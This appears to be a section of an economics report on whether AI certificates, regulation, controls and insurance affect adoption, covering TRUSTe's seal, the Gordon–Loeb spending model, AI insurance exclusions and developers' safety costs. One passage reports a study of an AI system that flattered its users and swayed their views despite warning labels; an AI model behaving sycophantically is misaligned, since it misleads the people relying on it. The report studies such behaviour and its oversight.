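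The two health-record studies conflict less than they appear to, because both found that privacy rules without financial help slowed adoption of the technology. Miller and Tucker also estimated an average effect across very different laws, so poorly designed laws in some states could have hidden the effect of a well-designed law in another. Design matters because a consent rule limits sharing but also gives reluctant patients a reason to agree to it, while a rule that only makes sharing harder gives them less reason to agree.

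Subsidies for AI controls might work in the same way, especially for small firms, because fixed costs burden them most. But a subsidy would speed adoption only where distrust is an obstacle. Most firms that don't use AI say they have no use for it, and paying for their controls wouldn't change that.

### Certificates that attract bad sellers

When a certificate is too easy to get, companies that hold it can be less trustworthy than those that don't. In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked about half a million popular sites against data from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose software visited websites and recorded spam, harmful downloads and scams. Of the sites with TRUSTe's seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it.

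Edelman derives a simple test for whether a certificate is informative. Seeing it should raise a buyer's confidence only if trustworthy sellers are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones:

P(certificate | trustworthy) > P(certificate | untrustworthy)

Untrustworthy sites were more likely than trustworthy ones to have TRUSTe's seal: about 0.38% had it (50 of 13,198), compared with 0.17% of trustworthy sites (874 of 516,183). A careful visitor should therefore have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal. The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or asked for email addresses, whose operators have more ways to misbehave.

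TRUSTe relied heavily on sites' descriptions of their own practices. The sites also paid its fees, so it lost money when it turned one away. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints from the public since January 2003 and had not required any site to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to make changes first. This doesn't answer the criticism, because the scheme could still end up with bad members if bad sites were keener to apply. A fairer objection is that Edelman and TRUSTe measured different things. A site could keep to its privacy policy and still send people excessive email, which TRUSTe's rules allowed and SiteAdvisor penalised. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But visitors probably took the seal as a sign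 of general good conduct, and by that standard it misled them.

A stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that rates businesses, did better. Only three of its 287 certified sites (about 1%) were untrustworthy, though with so few sites the difference from uncertified ones could be due to chance. The Bureau examined applicants in detail, which created a backlog, and it had issued only 631 certificates when it closed the scheme to new applicants. Strict certification may therefore be too slow and expensive to cover a large market.

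Hundreds of firms renewed TRUSTe's seal every year, even though buyers should eventually learn to ignore worthless certificates. Edelman suggests that the seal remains worth paying for because some visitors learn slowly or never learn. Bad assurance can therefore speed adoption too, by persuading people to trust something they shouldn't, so a rise in sales after certification is not evidence that the product is safe.

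### Do AI certificates have the same weakness?

AI certificates share some features that made TRUSTe's seal unreliable, so they could plausibly attract careless vendors too. A vendor that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses and pays its auditor. Under the EU AI Act, the developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems will assess their own compliance. Participants in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study about AI labels, had mixed feelings about self-certification. One wanted a central body so that not everyone could invent a label.

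Buyers can also misread what a certificate covers. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1999 study of a web seal that certified a site's business and security practices. Shoppers who saw the seal expected better products, although it didn't cover product quality. Buyers could make the same mistake with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which doesn't guarantee any particular model's answers. The vendor may also replace the model a month after the audit.

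Business buyers should be harder to mislead than shoppers who glance at a logo. A large insurer, for example, can ask for the audit report, run its own tests and refuse to sign until the contract makes the vendor liable for leaks. But a ten-person firm where nobody can interpret an audit report is in much the same position as the shoppers who relied on TRUSTe's seal.

Guarantees, one of the remedies Akerlof proposed, are harder to fake than logos. Suppose a vendor promises to pay €500,000 if its system leaks a customer's data. The promise costs a careful vendor with a 1% chance of a leak €5,000 on average. It costs a careless vendor with a 15% chance €75,000, which is more than the €60,000 the vendor would gain by passing for careful. Only the careful vendor will make the promise, provided it has the money to keep it and buyers can prove where a leak came from. TRUSTe offered no such guarantee,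 and it told visitors in its terms not to rely on its certificates.

A good certificate could also speed adoption by saving buyers from repeating the same checks, even if it didn't increase their trust in AI. At the rates used earlier, a firm spends 40 hours, or €4,000, on assessing a vendor. If a certificate could safely replace half of that work, each buyer would save €2,000 and finish its review sooner, and a €50,000 audit would pay for itself once 25 buyers had used it. If buyers ask for the certificate and still do all their own checks, it only adds to the overhead.

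### What people say about trusting AI

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey on the subject. Researchers questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. On average, 83% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if particular safeguards were in place. The share ranged from 86% for a right to keep one's data out of the system down to 74% for assurance by an independent third party. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which sells such assurance, helped fund the survey, though the university's researchers ran it independently.

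These answers are weak evidence about adoption, because the question didn't ask people to accept a higher price or a slower service in return for a safeguard. Low public awareness is another obstacle, as 83% of respondents didn't know of any law or policy that applied to AI in their country. A law can hardly reassure people who have never heard of it, although it could protect them and so prevent scandals that would discourage them from using AI.

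People who considered AI regulation adequate were much more likely to trust AI (a correlation of 0.67) and to use it (0.45). Good regulation may encourage use, but it is equally possible that people who like AI, or trust institutions in general, answer all the questions favourably.

Employees' use of AI suggests that a lack of trust isn't the main barrier to adoption. In the 17 countries surveyed in both years, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% in 2022 to 67% in 2024, while average trust in it fell slightly. Gillespie and colleagues think employees became more realistic about AI as they encountered its mistakes. Those employees may trust a tool less and still find it worth using.

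Among employees who never used AI at work, 58% said it wasn't useful or necessary for their job and only 12% said they didn't trust it. Since 27% of employees never used it, about 3% of all employees avoided it out of distrust (0.27 × 0.12). In several rich countries, including the United States and Australia, 15–20% of non-users cited distrust. About 35% of employees in advanced economies never used AI, so distrust would account for at most about 7% of employees there. These figures leave out people who use AI for trivial tasks and would use it for more important ones if they trusted it. Those people may matter more to a firm that is trying to get beyond light use.

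### What certificates and labels do in experiments

Tausch and colleagues tested assurance more directly by asking 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it to give an adviser to invest. One group was offered an AI adviser with no stated checks, another an AI adviser certified by TÜV, a well-known German inspection organisation, and a third an AI adviser with a mathematical proof that it followed customers' preferences. A fourth group was offered a certified human adviser.

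| Adviser | Average amount invested | Trust before results (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no stated checks | €51,673 | 3.16 |
| AI, certified | €54,454 | 3.06 |
| AI, mathematically verified | €56,020 | 3.04 |
| Human, certified | €59,696 | 3.27 |

The differences between the three AI advisers were not statistically significant. The largest was about €4,300, with a margin of error of roughly €7,600, so verification could have raised investment by almost €12,000 or reduced it by about €3,300. The experiment therefore can't rule out a worthwhile effect. Its wording may also have weakened the certificate's effect, because participants read that certification did not ensure the adviser worked correctly, an accurate caveat that few vendors would include in their marketing.

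Results affected trust far more than certificates did. The researchers later told participants that the adviser had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year over five years, partly because of market conditions. Trust differed between the two groups by 1.25 standard deviations, a very large effect. A vendor with a few good years may therefore win more trust than a competitor with a better audit, even if the good years were due to luck.

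Some experiments found that older web seals increased trust, while others found no effect. Tausch and colleagues cite one possible explanation, that seals help only sellers whom buyers don't already trust. If the same is true of AI, a certificate would help an unknown start-up more than it would help Microsoft. That would make the market more competitive but might not persuade many more firms to use AI.

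Words alone can also improve people's impressions. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. Those who read "trustworthy" expected the technology to be easier to use and more benevolent, but they didn't judge specific situations differently. Any vendor can print the word on its website, so it is too easy to fake to be a credible signal.

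Honest warnings slightly reduce trust. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a study of 2,610 people who used an AI system that tended to flatter its users. Some saw a label that disclosed this tendency or described its possible effects. The labels lowered people's trust and their stated wish to return by between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. At 0.15 standard deviations, the average person who saw a label would be less keen to return than about 56% of those who saw none. The labels had little effect on how far the AI swayed people's views, so they gave users little protection.

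News of regulation also discouraged the American managers in Lee and colleagues' experiment, at least in their plans. The other participants in these experiments weren't making decisions about AI at work. The people who decide whether a hospital or a law firm uses AI have more to lose from a mistake. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people who worked in medicine, law, journalism or the public sector, or closely with people in those fields. Legal and professional liability influenced their choices. A defence lawyer objected to computer-generated scores of a defendant's risk of reoffending because a lawyer can cross-examine an expert witness but not a score. A certificate wouldn't meet that objection, but a control that made someone accountable for the score might.

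One clinician described growing interest among colleagues after their hospital launched a secure language model for all its clinicians. This is the clearest sign in the interviews that a control encouraged use, although better technology and easier access could also explain the interest. The financial company FinCo also built a secure chatbot, but employees needed two permissions to use it and many went back to unapproved tools. A secure system seems more likely to increase use when staff can log in without seeking permission.

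### From stated trust to purchases

None of these surveys and experiments recorded a purchase. The health-record studies are the only evidence here that connects safeguards with what organisations adopted, and they are an imperfect guide to AI because they concern a technology whose value depends on sharing.

Sellers could fairly easily test whether a seal or certificate increases sales. Edelman points out that a website can show a seal to randomly chosen visitors and count how many of them buy. An AI vendor could do the same on its sign-up page for small firms. Large contracts are harder to study because a vendor often gets a certificate after a big customer asks for it, which would make the sale look like a result of the certificate. Researchers could avoid this problem by studying only the vendor's other customers.

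Another test is how buyers react to safety failures. If trust drives purchases, a vendor that discloses a serious failure should lose business to competitors in the following months, and payment records like Ramp's could show the loss. Researchers would have to look at spending as well as customer numbers, and account for price cuts and new models. Both were common in the summer of 2026, so a fall in one vendor's share then could easily have been unrelated to safety.

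### Companies that cite the AI Act

Companies outside the EU have begun to refer to the EU AI Act in their public statements, which some commentators see as another sign that strict rules build trust. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* describes an analysis of 2,973 companies by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity linked to the news and information company. Of the companies that cited the Act, 47% had their headquarters outside the EU.

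That percentage represents a small number of firms. Only 13% of the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those, or about 205 firms, cited the Act. The 47% of those 205 from outside the EU are about 96 firms, or 3% of the sample. The dataset draws on public disclosures and survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, so it may miss firms that have a framework but don't disclose it.

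Many of the firms outside the EU probably do have a legal obligation to follow the Act, although Hajdari writes that they have none. The same article explains that the Act also covers foreign companies whose AI systems or output people use in the EU, and many of the American firms have a large European business. The Brussels Times' opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* gives more convincing motives for following the Act: keeping access to the European market and avoiding fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A firm with those motives is protecting its sales in Europe, and its customers may not care about the Act.

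Companies disagree about whether the Act will build trust. In Deloitte's survey of German firms, *AI Act Survey 2024* (2024), 34.9% expected it to increase trust in AI and 30.8% did not. Deloitte advises firms on compliance, so it had no obvious reason to understate the benefits.

Citing a law also takes little effort, so it is a poor signal in a market for lemons. Only 12.4% of the companies in the dataset required a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those hadn't worked out how to do it. An earlier report from the same project found that 72% of companies carried out no AI impact assessments, according to Thomson Reuters. Large AI developers have done little better with the Act's requirement to publish a summary of their training data, which already applies to them. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*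 reports that some offered only a paragraph or two while the European Commission still lacked the power to enforce the rule.

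## How much should a firm spend on AI controls, and on which ones?

A firm should keep adding controls until another euro spent on them would prevent only a euro of expected loss. The cost has to include delay and lost usefulness, which can lower the right budget considerably. Counting harm to customers and strangers raises it, but firms have little reason to count harm they don't pay for. A firm can also get more safety from the same money by choosing controls that cause little delay and using them where failures would do the most damage.

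### The Gordon–Loeb model

The standard model comes from computer security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend on protecting information such as a customer list. In their model, the firm chooses its spending *z* to maximise

(v − S(z, v))L − z

Here *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, and *S(z, v)* is the chance if it spends an extra *z*. *L* is the cost of a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one, so the expected loss without extra controls is *vL*. The same reasoning applies to AI failures that involve no attacker, such as a wrong answer.

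Suppose the hypothetical insurer expects its customer-service assistant to cause €1 million of losses a year, and that

S = v / (1 + z/100,000)

The first €100,000 of controls halves the risk, but the second €100,000 only reduces it from a half to a third. The insurer should stop when one more euro prevents exactly one euro of loss:

10 / (1 + z/100,000)² = 1

This gives z = 100,000 × (√10 − 1), or about €216,000, and expected losses fall to €316,000. Spending another €100,000 would reduce them by only €76,000.

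If each euro spent on controls also causes a euro of delay costs, the insurer should stop spending at about €124,000, where one more euro prevents two euros of loss. Expected losses are then €447,000, which is higher than if the insurer had ignored the delay and spent €216,000, but it is €54,000 better off overall. Equally effective controls that caused no delay would save it about €162,000 a year.

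Some uses of AI don't justify any extra controls. In this example, if the expected loss is below €100,000, even the first euro spent on controls prevents less than a euro of loss. Counting delay raises the threshold to €200,000. The expected loss from a tool that summarises public news for the insurer's staff would probably be below both thresholds.

A firm shouldn't always spend the most on its most vulnerable systems. Gordon and Loeb showed that when very vulnerable information is also very expensive to protect, a firm may do better to spend on moderately vulnerable information. In one of their examples, with *L* at $400,000, spending pays only if an attack's chance of success is between about 10% and 70%. If almost anyone could trick the insurer's assistant into revealing claims files, disconnecting it from the files might be cheaper than defending it. The model doesn't include this option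 because spending in the model reduces only the chance that an attack succeeds, not the damage it does.

### The 37% limit

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that a firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of its expected loss. They proved it for two broad families of *S*. In one of them, each extra euro removes the same proportion of whatever risk remains:

S = v × e^(−z/k)

The firm should then spend k × ln(vL/k). If *x* is vL/k, spending as a share of the expected loss is ln(x)/x, which peaks at 1/e when *x* equals *e*. With *k* at €100,000, for example, the share peaks at an expected loss of about €272,000, for which the firm should spend €100,000. The share is lower for smaller expected losses because there is less worth preventing, and for larger ones because spending rises more slowly than the loss.

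The 37% is a ceiling, and the right share is usually lower. The formula in the insurer's example has a ceiling of 25%. The insurer's €216,000 is about 22% of its expected loss.

The proof also assumes that a firm can buy protection in small amounts with no fixed cost, a condition that people who quote the limit often omit. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where Gordon and Loeb taught, summarised the result as showing that firms should generally spend only a small fraction of the expected loss. But if the only effective control costs €800,000 and removes a €1 million expected loss, the firm should buy it, although it costs 80% of the loss. Many AI controls have large fixed costs, so the limit is less reliable for a small firm that has not yet set up any.

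The firm in the model is also risk-neutral, which means it cares only about average losses. It would treat a guaranteed loss of €1 million and a 1% chance of losing €100 million as equally bad. A firm worth €20 million shouldn't, because the larger loss would bankrupt it. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses for this reason, and they note that a more cautious firm would spend more. The model also covers only a single period, so it doesn't show how a firm should spread its spending over time or what it might learn by waiting.

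Few deployers know their expected loss or how much a given control reduces it, which makes the model hard to apply precisely, but moderate errors in these estimates raise total costs fairly little. If the insurer's true expected loss were €2 million, it should spend €347,000. Spending €216,000 instead would make its total costs, including losses, only 7% higher than necessary. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten would do much more harm, and an error of that size is quite possible for rare failures.

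### Harm to outsiders

A firm that counts only its own losses spends too little whenever a failure also hurts other people. Suppose the assistant's failures cost outsiders as much as they cost the insurer, for instance because fraudsters use leaked bank details and the victims can't prove where the leak came from. The total expected loss is then €2 million, and the best amount to spend, counting everyone's losses, is about €347,000.

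The insurer has no financial reason to raise its spending from €216,000 to €347,000. The extra €131,000 would prevent €185,000 of harm, but only half of that harm would fall on the insurer, so it would lose about €38,000 by doing what is best overall. Competition can make such a loss harder to accept, for developers as well as deployers.

| What the firm counts | Spending on controls | Remaining risk, as a share of the original |
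|---|---|---|
| Its own losses | €216,000 | 32% |
| Its own losses and delay | €124,000 | 45% |
| Its own losses and harm to outsiders | €347,000 | 22% |
| Its own losses, delay and harm to outsiders | €216,000 | 32% |

In the last row, delay and harm to outsiders cancel out only because the example makes them equally important. An internal tool for drafting reports may face long delays in review but do hardly any harm to outsiders, so its owner is more likely to spend too much on controls. A system that decides who can buy health insurance could easily do more harm to applicants than to the firm.

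Liability makes the firm pay for the harm it does to others. If victims could recover all their losses, the insurer would choose to spend €347,000 without any further rule. If they recovered half, it would spend about €287,000. Liability works less well when victims can't trace the harm or when the firm is too poor to pay. It can also deter useful products. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

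Insurance can weaken a firm's incentive to spend on controls. Suppose a firm with the same risk buys a policy that covers 80% of its own losses at a fixed premium. It now bears only €200,000 of the €1 million expected loss, so it would spend €41,000 on controls. If the premium instead fell by a euro for every euro of expected claims that controls prevented, the firm would again spend €216,000. Insurers can also require particular controls before selling a policy.

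Regulation can require the spending directly, which helps where victims can't sue, but the regulator then has to know how risky each use is. A system with a tenth of the risk would cause an expected €200,000 of harm, including harm to outsiders, and would justify only €41,000 of controls. Requiring €347,000 of controls for it would cost more than the expected harm. This is a strong argument for different rules at different levels of risk, as in the EU AI Act.

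### AI exclusions in business insurance

American insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the exclusions define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. That definition would include almost any chatbot.

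The broadest of three AI exclusions applies to injuries, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). A second excludes only personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to a firm's products and completed work. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and claims against directors. This exclusion also applies to claims about a firm's own AI policies and procedures.

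The exclusions are in use, but nobody has published the share of policies that contain them. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of exclusions in force in August, and no replacement among the products state regulators had approved. In September, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) put the number of general liability policies with the exclusion in the thousands. The United States has millions of businesses, so this is probably still a small part of the market. It seems to be growing. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies and warned that most clients hadn't checked their cover.

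An exclusion in one policy doesn't always leave a firm uninsured. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that cyber, professional and directors' policies may still pay for some AI losses. The general liability exclusion would also matter little when the hypothetical insurer's typical failure occurs and a customer wrongly believes that a policy covers flood damage. The customer's loss is financial, and general liability policies don't normally cover that anyway. Exclusions in professional policies would matter much more to this insurer.

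Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that broad AI exclusions could make policies less attractive and that some insurers might instead cover AI for an extra premium. In Britain, some insurers are rewriting policies to include AI explicitly, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

Exclusions should lead deployers to spend more on controls, because deployers then bear losses that their insurer would have covered. In the example, a firm that lost its 80% cover would raise its spending from €41,000 to €216,000 if it noticed the change. But exclusions don't make the firm count harm to outsiders, and they can leave victims worse off if an uninsured firm can't pay them. Cover that costs less for firms with good controls would protect victims better and still reward care. To price it, insurers need data on AI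 failures, which they won't collect if they exclude AI altogether.

### When damage can't be undone

The Gordon–Loeb model assumes that the firm has already decided to use AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) examines how fast society should adopt a technology that raises growth but might turn out to be harmful. If the harm appears, some sectors won't be able to switch back. Schools, for example, might not be able to drop chatbots even after learning that they harm students. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none will come.

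In this model, a sector should adopt the technology when

this year's gain > (chance of disaster this year) × (chance that the sector can't switch back) × (value of all future losses)

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrated the result by assuming a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, an average wait of 20 years if it does, and a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back. They assumed the damage in each sector is between one and five times its output. If AI adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, full adoption should take about 40 years. Their formula implies no adoption for the first 18 years, then adoption in about 3% of sectors after 20 years and nearly 80% after 40.

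The more AI raises growth, the more slowly it should be adopted, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. If AI adds 1.8 percentage points to growth, full adoption should take almost 60 years. This reasoning depends on damage growing in step with capability, which is plausible for disinformation and cyberattacks but less so for a customer-service assistant's wrong answers.

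The numbers are only illustrative. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% figure by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They also assumed that AI starts out no better than the technology it replaces, so adopting it brings no gain at first. If AI were already 20% better, the first sectors would adopt it after about three years instead of 18 under the same formula, and the last after about 35 years instead of 43. The abstract of the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, makes the slightly more cautious claim that the best path "typically" speeds up over time.

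Firms in the model adopt AI too early because they count only part of the damage it could cause. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, starting with uses that are profitable for them and harmful to everyone else. A tax on each sector equal to the uncounted damage would solve this, but a government would need to know a lot to set it. A simpler policy is to allow AI where potential harm is low and prohibit it elsewhere until the risk is clearer.

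Yu and colleagues cite the model to help explain why large American companies are adopting AI gradually. The model doesn't support that use, because it describes what would be best for society and implies that firms move too fast. The slow adoption in Yu and colleagues' data needs another explanation, such as cost or lack of skills.

Gans, the model's main critic, objects to the assumption that society learns about harm just by waiting. If people discover harms only by using AI, they learn nothing by delaying. Suppose AI brings €1 billion of benefits a year but has a 30% chance of also doing €4 billion of damage a year. The expected loss in the first year is €200 million. But a year of full use would reveal whether the damage is real, and society could then stop if it is. If next year's money is worth 90% of this year's, the second year is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × €1 billion, or €630 million. Adopting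 AI is therefore worth €430 million over the two years.

Without the option to stop, the best choice in the same example is not to adopt. At a slightly lower risk of 26%, the best choice is to start with about half of full use and expand if nothing goes wrong. Both sides therefore agree that irreversible harm calls for caution, and Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use in a few sectors might help people learn. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people discover the harm by using the technology or simply as time passes.

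How much a firm should spend, and on which controls, depends on the kind of harm. Customers will quickly complain about an AI assistant's wrong answers, so a firm learns about them by using the assistant. Unfair pricing can remain hidden for years because each customer sees only one price, so a firm is more likely to find it by testing the system before release. In a separate commentary, Gans (2024) recommends finding ways to make AI adoption more reversible. A firm can do this by keeping its old procedure working and retaining enough staff who know how to use it.

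### Shorter queues

A review team that can handle ten proposals a week might seem to have room for 9.5. But proposals arrive irregularly and some take longer than others, so the team is sometimes idle and can't get that time back when several arrive at once. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submission to decision is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

When the number of proposals rises from eight to 9.5 a week, an increase of less than a fifth, the average time to a decision rises from half a week to two weeks. A firm that keeps its reviewers almost fully busy saves on salaries, but everyone else waits longer for decisions.

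Exempting low-risk proposals from review shortens the queue. If 40% of the 9.5 proposals are low-risk and skip the review, 5.7 remain and the average time falls from two weeks to less than a quarter of a week. To achieve the same by hiring, the firm would need almost 40% more reviewing capacity. The improvement is smaller if the low-risk proposals are also quicker to review. If they take half as long as the others, the team can handle only eight of the harder proposals a week, and the average time falls to 0.43 weeks, or about three days.

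The firm can compare this saving with the harm that the exempted reviews would have prevented. With 9.5 proposals arriving each week and a two-week wait, 19 are in review at any moment. If each week of delay costs €1,000 per proposal, the queue costs €19,000 a week. Even on the less favourable assumption, the exemption cuts this to about €2,500, a saving of roughly €4,300 for each exempted proposal. The exemption is worthwhile unless a review would have prevented more than that in expected losses. That is unlikely for a tool that summarises public documents but quite likely for one that reads medical files.

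Departments will be tempted to describe their projects as low-risk. The firm can limit this by defining "low-risk" with facts that are easy to check, such as whether the system uses personal data or interacts with customers, and by reviewing a few exempted projects at random.

### Checking less as evidence builds up

Firms can also reduce checking in stages after release. Suppose a clinic lets an AI system issue acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A doctor must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. From then on, a doctor checks only a weekly sample.

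The middle stage is the most useful part of this design. Doctors still review every case, but patients no longer wait for the review, so the clinic removes the delay before it reduces checking. This works because using the wrong acne cream for a few days rarely does serious harm. It would be a poor plan for a drug that could kill a patient before the review.

The number of cases limits what each stage can establish. If doctors find no serious mistakes in 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 cases without a serious mistake, the upper limit is about 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne, but a firm that needs to show a failure rate below one in 10,000 would have to check about 30,000 cases without finding a failure.

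Sampling is good at detecting a large drop in quality but often misses a small one. Suppose a doctor checks 20 prescriptions a week. If one prescription in ten is wrong, the doctor has an 88% chance of seeing at least one mistake in the first week. If one in a hundred is wrong, the chance is 18%.

If the hypothetical insurer checked 5% of its 10,000 monthly replies instead of all of them, the work would take 17 hours rather than 333, saving about €10,000 a month at €32 an hour. If 1% of the replies are wrong, about 95 more faulty replies would reach customers each month. Sampling is worthwhile only if a faulty reply costs less than about €107 on average, including the harm to the customer. A wrong opening time costs much less than that, but a wrong promise about flood cover can cost thousands. The insurer should sample replies about matters such as opening times and keep checking every reply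 about cover. It should also return to full checking when the vendor replaces the model, since the earlier results may no longer apply.

### Getting a budget and using it well

The people who run controls rarely set their own budgets. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, from 2019 to August 2025, of people who build AI in companies. More than 120 of them mention that companies give responsible AI work, such as testing for bias, a lower priority than other AI development. Staff described small teams, short deadlines and superficial tests, and the problem was worse in start-ups. These findings are only weak evidence that firms underinvest, because specialists in most fields would like more money for their work.

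Deng and colleagues found four arguments that staff use to win support: the work can take less effort, it protects long-term profit and reputation, customers want it, and current or future law requires it. Customer demand worked best when it was specific. In two of the studies, work on explaining AI decisions gained support after customers visibly asked for it. Some companies hired staff and wrote policies before new rules applied because they expected them.

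Appeals to profit have a drawback, since several studies describe companies that adopted fairness tools mainly for publicity or acted ethically only when it suited the business. In the Gordon–Loeb model, arguments about profit can justify spending up to €216,000, but only law, liability or conscience can justify raising it to €347,000.

The evidence on budgets comes mostly from interviews, which 106 of the review's 161 studies used, with an average of 27 participants. Only two studies ran controlled experiments. The review therefore shows what staff believe persuaded their managers, which may not be what actually persuaded them. Most of the studies also looked at older kinds of AI rather than generative models.

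A firm can become safer while spending less on controls, so the size of its budget isn't a reliable measure of safety. If better tools made the insurer's controls twice as effective per euro, the best amount to spend would fall from €216,000 to €174,000, and the remaining expected loss would also fall, from €316,000 to €224,000.

Spending on controls also achieves little if nobody can act on the problems they reveal. When Simons and Broniatowski tested the NIST framework with simulated staff at a lender, only 57 of the 120 responses improved oversight across the organisation, for example by getting a problem to someone who could decide what to do about it, and only 22 plausibly reduced risk.

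Authority made the biggest difference. All 30 responses from simulated top executives improved oversight, compared with six of 30 from middle managers and three of 30 from the people who ran the systems. The test partly builds in this result, since a response scored well only if it connected a problem to someone with the power to act, which executives already have. But in real firms too, the employees who use a system every day are usually the first to notice that it is going wrong, and they often can't stop it.

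The kind of AI mattered too. For a conventional model that scored loan applications, 17 of 60 responses plausibly reduced risk, compared with five of 60 for an assistant based on a language model. A scoring model has thresholds and error rates that someone can monitor and adjust, but much of an assistant's risk comes from how far employees rely on it. When employees in the simulation had gradually come to rely on the assistant too much, none of the 20 responses plausibly reduced the risk, although most described the problem well.

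A language model also scored the responses, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the results still suggest an inexpensive control that few budgets include. The hypothetical insurer could let any claims handler who finds a serious error suspend the assistant for that type of question, and require a named manager to decide within a day whether to switch it back on. Most of the cost would be the time employees spend writing replies by hand during the suspension.

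## Does competition reward or punish AI developers that invest in safety?

Competition probably rewards developers for safety that protects their own customers and mildly punishes them for safety that protects everyone else. A business will pay more for an AI agent that doesn't delete its files, but it gains little when the developer stops criminals from misusing the same model. Several developers delayed or restricted their models for safety reasons in 2026, but there is little sign so far that they lost customers over it.

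### What safety costs a developer

A developer's safety investment includes researchers' salaries and computing power for filters and monitoring. It also includes the revenue the developer gives up when its filters block legitimate requests, when it leaves an ability out of a model, or when it delays a release to run more tests.

The monitoring system OpenAI introduced in August 2026 for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers, and the company said it wouldn't bill customers for this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Computing is AI companies' largest expense, so the total cost of monitoring depends mainly on how much of that computing the system covers. For a hypothetical developer with $10 billion in annual revenue and $6 billion in computing expenses, monitoring a quarter of its computing would cost $300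 million a year (0.2 × 0.25 × $6 billion), or 3% of revenue. Monitoring all of it would cost $1.2 billion, or 12%.

Filters that look for a few dangerous topics have become much cheaper. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that its "constitutional classifiers", which block requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, added 23.7% to the cost of running a model and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 it reported that a newer version added about 1% to the cost and wrongly refused 0.05% of traffic. At that rate the hypothetical insurer would lose five of its 10,000 monthly replies. Filters against hacking probably block more legitimate work, because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

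Delays may cost more than either. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks in August and put its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that stricter security had already caused "significant costs and delays" to its research, but gives no amount. Delays are expensive because models go out of date quickly. If a model earns most of its money in the six months before something better appears, releasing it two months late could lose a third of those earnings.

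### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled what happens when safety slows a developer down. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, each developer has a capability *c*, which reflects its talent and money, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 to 1. The level of safety is its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. Its score is

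c − s

and the highest score wins. The winner gets a prize of 1 if there is no disaster, and everyone gets 0 if there is one.

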